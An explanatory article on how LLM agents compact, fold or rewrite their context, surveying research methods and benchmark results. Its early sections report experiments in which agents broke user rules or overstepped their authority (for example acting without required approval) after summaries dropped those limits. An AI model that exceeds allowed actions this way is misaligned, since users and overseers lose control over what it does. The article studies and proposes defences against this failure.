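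Controlled experiments show that compaction can cause this kind of failure. Chen (*Governance Decay*, 2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. A long stretch of ordinary work followed, and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history in context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 percent of runs. For five of the models, an automated check determined whether the rule had survived in the summary. Those models never broke the rule when it had survived, and broke it in 38 percent of runs when it hadn't.

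The choice of summarizer affected rule violations more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Shorter summaries lost more rules, and the violation rate rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78 percent after four rounds.

Violations of company-specific rules, such as spending limits, rose by 50 percentage points, but violations involving things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing private data, rose by only 6. A builder who tests only for obviously harmful actions could therefore miss the problem. Truncation did well on AppWorld but was the worst method here, with a violation rate of 38 percent, compared with 26 percent for summaries in the same comparison. Rules usually come early in a conversation, so truncation drops them first.

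Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Missing Boundary* that summaries omit rules because a report of what the agent has done and what remains can seem complete without mentioning what the agent must not do. They tested the effects of such omissions in simulated workplaces. In one task, an agent could prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software but needed approval to go ahead. Across four such tasks, agents overstepped their authority in 87 percent of runs when the summary omitted the limits, and never when it included them. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the 87 percent measures how often agents overstepped once the limits were gone, not how often summaries lose them. They also chose the four tasks because violations had been common in them.

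Models can stop following prohibitions even without compaction. In an example from *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 was supposed to include an incident number in every reply and never use bullet points. By turn 13, it still included the number every time but used bullet points in 63 percent of replies. A check for required content alone would have missed the bullet points.

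### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest protection is to keep rules in a part of the context that the harness never summarizes. Many harnesses preserve the system message, which holds the instructions at the top of the context. When Chen put the rule there, compaction caused no additional violations. When the rule was in a user's message, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points.

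Users often state rules in the middle of a conversation, as the jacket customer did. Chen proposes pinning these rules, which means the harness copies each one into a separate store and adds it back word for word after every compaction. Pinning took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models. The agents still completed 99 percent of permitted actions, compared with 90 percent when the rule was part of the full history, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

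Pinning works only if the harness can identify a rule, quote it and keep it up to date. Once the customer writes, "Order the Skua," a pinned ban on ordering should no longer block that purchase but should still block others.

The model may break a rule even when the rule is in its context, so the harness should use ordinary code to enforce rules about actions that are expensive or hard to undo. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm whose harness stores an obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks each route before the arm moves. The catalogue's ordering tool could likewise refuse any order that the customer hasn't confirmed by clicking a button, so that the agent can't buy the jacket without permission, whatever its summary has left out.

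## Training agents to manage their own context

Rules that trim context after a set number of tokens or rounds don't account for what the agent will need later or whether it has finished a subtask. A harness that compacts the history at 20,000 tokens may do so when the catalogue agent is halfway through comparing jackets, and one that keeps only the last three results may discard stock levels that the answer depends on.

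The model is better placed to decide because its context contains the customer's request and the work so far. But it may not use this information. GPT-5.5, for example, never wrote a note in the book tests. ACON dealt with this by improving the summary prompt. The methods below mostly change the model itself, usually through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each run, and training makes the choices in high-scoring runs more likely.

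### Rewriting a small state every round

In *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the agent rewrites its memory in every round. The model's input is the task, the last state it wrote, its latest call and the result. It writes a new state, which mixes notes with reasoning, and then its next call. The harness deletes the older material, so anything the new state omits is lost.

Zhou and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B and rewarded only correct answers, not short states. The agent still had to carry facts forward to use them in its answer. Each training task combined two questions. Because the context changed every round, the researchers joined the rounds into one sequence for training and blocked each token from drawing on text that wasn't in the context when the model generated that token.

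The table shows the average number of correct answers when a task combined 2, 8 or 16 questions.

| | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions | Peak context with 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEM1, 7B | 0.71 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1,040 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B with MEM1's prompt, no training | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 1,330 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full history | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 4,330 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-14B, full history | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0.57 | 3,840 tokens |

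MEM1 answered only about two of the 16 questions correctly, though that was 3.5 times as many as the larger model. The limit of 20 rounds allowed little more than one search per question. The Qwen models also had no training on these tasks, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of a small state from that of training.

Single questions about Wikipedia allow a fairer comparison. Search-R1, an agent which was trained on such questions and keeps its full history, answered 44.5 percent correctly. MEM1 answered 40.5 percent correctly, with a peak context about half the size of Search-R1's.

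*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to long documents. At each step, the model receives the question, a memory of about 1,000 tokens and the next 5,000 tokens of the document, then overwrites the memory. After the last piece, it answers from the memory alone. The harness supplies the pieces in order, so the model selects only what to keep.

The trained 7B model answered 81.3 percent of questions correctly with 7,000-token documents and 71.9 percent with 3.5 million tokens. An untrained model of the same size, reading whole documents, fell from 52.3 percent at 7,000 tokens to 1.6 percent at 896,000. The untrained model could easily read 7,000 tokens at once, so most of the 29-point gap at that length probably comes from practice on the task. The trained model's much slower decline on longer documents is better evidence that the memory helps.

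This method can lose old facts in every round, while compaction can lose them only when the context fills. Even if each rewrite has a 99 percent chance of keeping a stock level, the level has only about a 62 percent chance of lasting from round 2 to round 50.

### Opening a branch for each subtask

Once a subtask is finished, an agent usually needs only its outcome. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, therefore gave an agent two extra tools, `branch` and `return`. The catalogue agent could use them like this:

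1. In its main thread, it calls `branch` with the instruction to find waterproof jackets under 500 grams that are in stock.
2. Inside the branch, the model sees the main thread and every step of the subtask.
3. It calls `return` with the message "Skua, 470 g, in stock. Tern, 430 g, out of stock."
4. The harness removes the branch's steps and adds the message to the main thread.

The harness removes text only from the end of the context, so everything before the branch stays in the cache. Suppose the catalogue agent's fifty rounds are divided into five branches of ten, with 200 tokens to open each branch and 200 to report its outcome. The model reads about 794,000 tokens, which costs about $0.66 with caching, compared with $1.00 for keeping everything and $0.83 for clearing in batches.

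When success was the only reward, training on web research lengthened the main thread from 12,200 to 22,300 tokens and lowered the share of runs that finished within the context limit from 81 to 74 percent. Sun and colleagues added penalties for work in the main thread once that thread filled half the window, for branches that strayed from their subtask, and for failed tool calls. With these penalties, the main thread averaged 7,800 tokens and 94 percent of runs finished within the limit.

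The next table compares versions of Seed-OSS-36B on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed collection of documents, and on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The full-history agent had a context window of 327,000 tokens, and the others had 32,000.

| | Web, untrained | Web, trained | Coding, untrained | Coding, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
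| Summary whenever the window fills | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Branches, rewarded for success only | 42.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| Branches, with the penalties | | 62.0% | | 58.0% |

Before training, branching did worse than keeping the full history. After training with the penalties, it answered 12 more web questions correctly and solved three more coding tasks, though even the larger gap could be partly luck. The full-history agent had no penalty for failed tool calls, and adding one might have helped it too.

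The agent with penalties used a smaller context window but made more tool calls than the trained agent with full history. It made 19 calls per web question and 97 per coding task, compared with 10 and 55.

### Folding at several scales

With branching, the agent has to recognize a subtask before starting it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentFold*, let the agent decide afterward. The model sees the question, the tool definitions, a series of summary blocks and the latest round in full. With its next tool call, it writes a folding instruction. In round 8 of the catalogue run, that could be:

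```json
{
  "range": [3, 7],
  "summary": "Weights are under weight_g. Tern 430 g, Skua 470 g."
}
```

This replaces everything from rounds 3 to 7 with one block. A range of `[7, 7]` would instead give round 7 its own block. The stock levels from round 2 can stay unchanged in a separate block until the agent chooses to merge it, whereas MEM1 would have to copy them every round.

AgentFold learned by imitation alone. Strong open models generated example runs, and the researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on them after discarding malformed steps and runs with too many errors. The resulting agent scored 36.2 percent on BrowseComp, and its context had reached only about 7,000 tokens after 100 rounds. It matched or beat much larger models such as DeepSeek-V3.1, but those models had different training, so the comparison doesn't measure how much folding contributed.

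### Learning summaries together with tool use

SUPO, another method from 2025, trains the model to write better summaries but leaves their timing to the harness. When the context is nearly full, the harness has the model summarize it. The model's input then consists of the task, its latest summary and any rounds since that summary. *ContextPilot* (2026) reproduced SUPO with a trigger at 28,500 tokens and a maximum input of 30,000.

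Training covers the tool calls and the summaries together, so the model learns both to write usable summaries and to work from them. *ECHO* (2026) compares this with a variant in which the agent selects up to eight earlier rounds to carry forward instead of merging everything into one summary.

The summarizing agent that Sun and colleagues trained works in much the same way. It solved two fewer web questions and 12 fewer coding tasks than the trained agent that kept its full history, but its context window was a tenth of the size.

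*CompactionRL* (2026) reports a similar result with GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. The model scored 61.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified after SUPO-style training. After training without compaction in a 160,000-token window, it scored 62.8 or 64.0 percent, depending on whether it compacted its history during the test. It scored 66.4 percent with CompactionRL's own method, which adds a critic, a part of the training system that estimates midway through a run how well the run is likely to end.

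### Why a late reward is a problem

Reinforcement learning usually scores a run only when it ends. In MemAgent, the model attempts the same question several times, and everything it writes in attempt $i$ gets the same credit:

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $G$ is the number of attempts. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets 0.75 and each of the others gets -0.25. Suppose the successful agent's first summary dropped the stock levels, and the agent happened to look them up again. Training then reinforces the bad summary as strongly as the useful search. These errors average out over many runs, but long runs take a lot of compute. DeLoop has less of this problem because it compares two calls made from the same context.

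A summary also changes everything the model sees afterward. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible downward spiral in which a poor summary omits a needed fact, the run fails, and training on that run makes later summaries worse. The paper argues that summarizing breaks an assumption of reinforcement learning, because the agent's own choices determine what it observes. This overstates how much summaries differ from other actions, since a search query also determines what the agent reads next. But a bad summary can do more damage because it can erase everything the agent has found, whereas a bad search usually adds one useless result.

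FoldAct makes three changes:

- It trains summaries separately from other actions, because summaries may be only a tenth of what the model writes. A summary earns 0.2 if it was used in a successful run and loses 0.2 if there was nothing to summarize.
- It penalizes the model for acting differently with a summary than it would with the full history.
- It trains on a random half of the rounds to save time.

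The penalty for acting differently is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$D = \sum_a p(a \mid \text{summary}) \ln \frac{p(a \mid \text{summary})}{p(a \mid \text{full history})}$$

If the summary has lost the stock levels, the agent might recommend the Tern with a probability of 80 percent and the Skua with 20 percent. With the full history, those probabilities would be 10 and 90 percent. The divergence between the two distributions is then about 1.36, and it would be 0 if they were the same.

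Training stayed stable with this penalty, but without it the model began writing long, repetitive text after step 50 and training collapsed at step 173. The evidence for this is a single pair of training curves. With the penalty, the share of exact answers rose from 26.7 to 29.5 percent on HotpotQA but barely changed on PopQA, another question set.

The penalty improved stability but slowed training, because the model also had to process the full histories. Each training step took 934 seconds with the penalty and 98 without it. The penalty also trains the agent to act as it would with a full history, and that behavior can get worse as the history grows.

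### Notes written in hindsight

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the agent already shows sometimes. In MEMENTO, the book-reading study discussed earlier, an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote valid notes in about 6 percent of its runs. When Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone, the agent almost stopped compacting its context within 20 training steps.

They therefore taught the model to take notes first:

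1. GLM-5.3 answered questions about books using search tools, and the researchers kept mostly successful runs.
2. GLM-5.3 then went back through each run and inserted notes after important discoveries, recording findings, mistakes and next steps.
3. Qwen3-8B learned to imitate about 6,000 of these runs.
4. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, valid notes and accurate estimates of confidence.

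A run's notes counted as valid if they met rules on timing, number and variety. For example, a note couldn't directly follow another. The rules didn't cover whether a note was useful.

During testing, the model received the question, its notes and the rounds since the last note, which together never exceeded 20,000 tokens. It could also return to an earlier note and try again if its confidence in an answer was low.

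| Correct answers | One window only | Notes carried into new windows | Notes and retries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 29.6% | 32.6% | 36.9% |
| Imitation | 34.4% | 46.6% | 59.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.8% |

Training without carrying notes forward accounted for 29 points of the 38-point improvement from the first figure in the table to the last. Carrying notes forward added 8 points. Retries added one point and used 43 percent of the tokens, so a builder could reasonably leave them out. On books not used in training, the full system scored 64.9 percent and the untrained model scored 39.8 percent.

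GLM-5.3 with the whole book in its context still scored about six points higher, but cost 26 times as much. GPT-5.5 scored 13.1 percent as an agent, but this doesn't measure its memory well, because it gave its answer in the required format in only 21.4 percent of runs. Its score corrected for format was 57.1 percent, about the same as with the whole book.

### Recording the current situation

A history or a summary of it records events, some of which later events have overtaken. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, replace the history with a belief state, an explicit record of how things stand and what remains unresolved. For the catalogue agent, it might be:

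```
SITUATION: Tern, 430 g, out of stock (seen in round 2).
           Skua, 470 g, in stock (seen in round 2).
GOAL: A waterproof jacket under 500 g that is in stock.
TO FIND OUT: Is the Skua still in stock?
TO DO: Recommend a jacket.
```

This method, called PoS, needs no training. After each tool result, the agent updates the record. A separate checker then looks for contradictions, such as a jacket that is both in and out of stock, and for claims without evidence. The harness also computes a health score over recent rounds:

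$$H = 1 - \max_X \big[P_X \max(S, R)\big]$$

$X$ is the type of open item (something to find out or to do), and $P_X$ is the share of those items that stay open throughout the period. $S$ is the share of rounds without progress, and $R$ measures how often the same situation recurs. If the only open item stays open for five rounds, four of them without progress, and the situation recurs half the time, $H$ is $1 - 1 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. When the score is too low, the harness restricts the next action, for example by requiring new evidence. This could catch a series of reworded searches that an exact-match loop detector would miss.

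PoS had the best overall results on four benchmarks with each of three models. On simulated household tasks, it scored up to 22.7 percent higher than the strongest alternative. This gain is relative, so if the alternative scored 60 percent, a gain of that size would put PoS at about 74 percent. The extra checks add work to each round. A record of the present could also omit past events that still matter, such as the failed filter on "weight".

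### Signals before the agent acts

A model's internal activity may show that it needs to compress its history before it does so. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 long runs. Another model labelled the points where the agent needed to compress its history or recall something that had left its context.

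The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the 4,096 numbers that represent the model's state just before its next action. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a random point with the need above a random point without it, where 0.5 is chance.

| Information used | Need to compress | Need to recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and number of rounds | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Length, rounds and other visible details | 0.758 | 0.549 |
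| The model's internal state | 0.831 | 0.765 |

Length therefore predicts fairly well when to compress, but it barely predicts when the agent will need earlier information. The labels are another model's judgments, though, and don't measure whether compressing at that point would have improved the run. The result also doesn't show that the agent uses the signal when it acts.

Wang and colleagues used the signal in PaMER, a system that decides when to compress the context and keeps old evidence in a searchable store. A separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B processes the context and supplies the signal, so PaMER can work with agents whose internal activity isn't accessible. However, this requires running a second model, and the signal reflects how that model processes the history, not how the agent does. PaMER reduced context use while keeping task performance competitive.

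### What training costs, and what carries over

The fairest of these comparisons give the full-history agent the same training as the agent that manages its context. Sun and colleagues and *CompactionRL* do this, and report much smaller gains than studies that compare a trained agent with untrained models. ContextPilot similarly trains SUPO on the same 1,000 examples as its own agent.

Training uses a substantial amount of computing before the agent saves any. *MaxIM* (2026) estimates that imitation takes about 2 percent of the computing needed for MemAgent's reinforcement learning. But imitation alone did worse than reinforcement learning in the studies that tested both. On single Wikipedia questions, for example, MEM1 scored 30.2 percent with imitation and 40.5 percent with reinforcement learning.

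There is less evidence that these skills transfer to other tools. MEM1, trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, answered 39.7 percent of questions using live web search, compared with 33.4 percent for an untrained model of the same size. But live web search is still a search tool, and the researchers trained a separate version for a simulated web shop. The branching agent, trained with at most ten branches, used an average of 32.6 branches on tasks that combined 50 questions, so its skill carried over to longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested their note-taking agent outside books.

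Stronger models may still benefit from this training. *ACM* (2026) found with Qwen3-4B that the benefit becomes measurable only once the model can sustain long runs on hard tasks. CompactionRL's gain with a 106-billion-parameter model is consistent with this finding, but none of these training experiments used the strongest commercial models.

### When a simple rule is better

Most agents should start with a fixed rule, because many runs never fill the window. Su and colleagues cite an analysis of GitHub Copilot in which only 7.8 percent of agent sessions triggered compaction, although those sessions used 44.2 percent of all tokens. A fixed rule also works well when the agent can easily fetch a lost result again, such as a jacket's weight. Summarizing every 50 rounds was enough for SLIM to work through 150 rounds of web research, and Lindenbauer and colleagues found that clearing old results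 usually did about as well as model-written summaries.

Training makes more sense for a team that can change the model's weights and runs many long, similar tasks with stable tools. The team also needs an automatic way to score success. A shop whose catalogue changes every month would probably do better to keep its rule and work on making its tools return smaller results.
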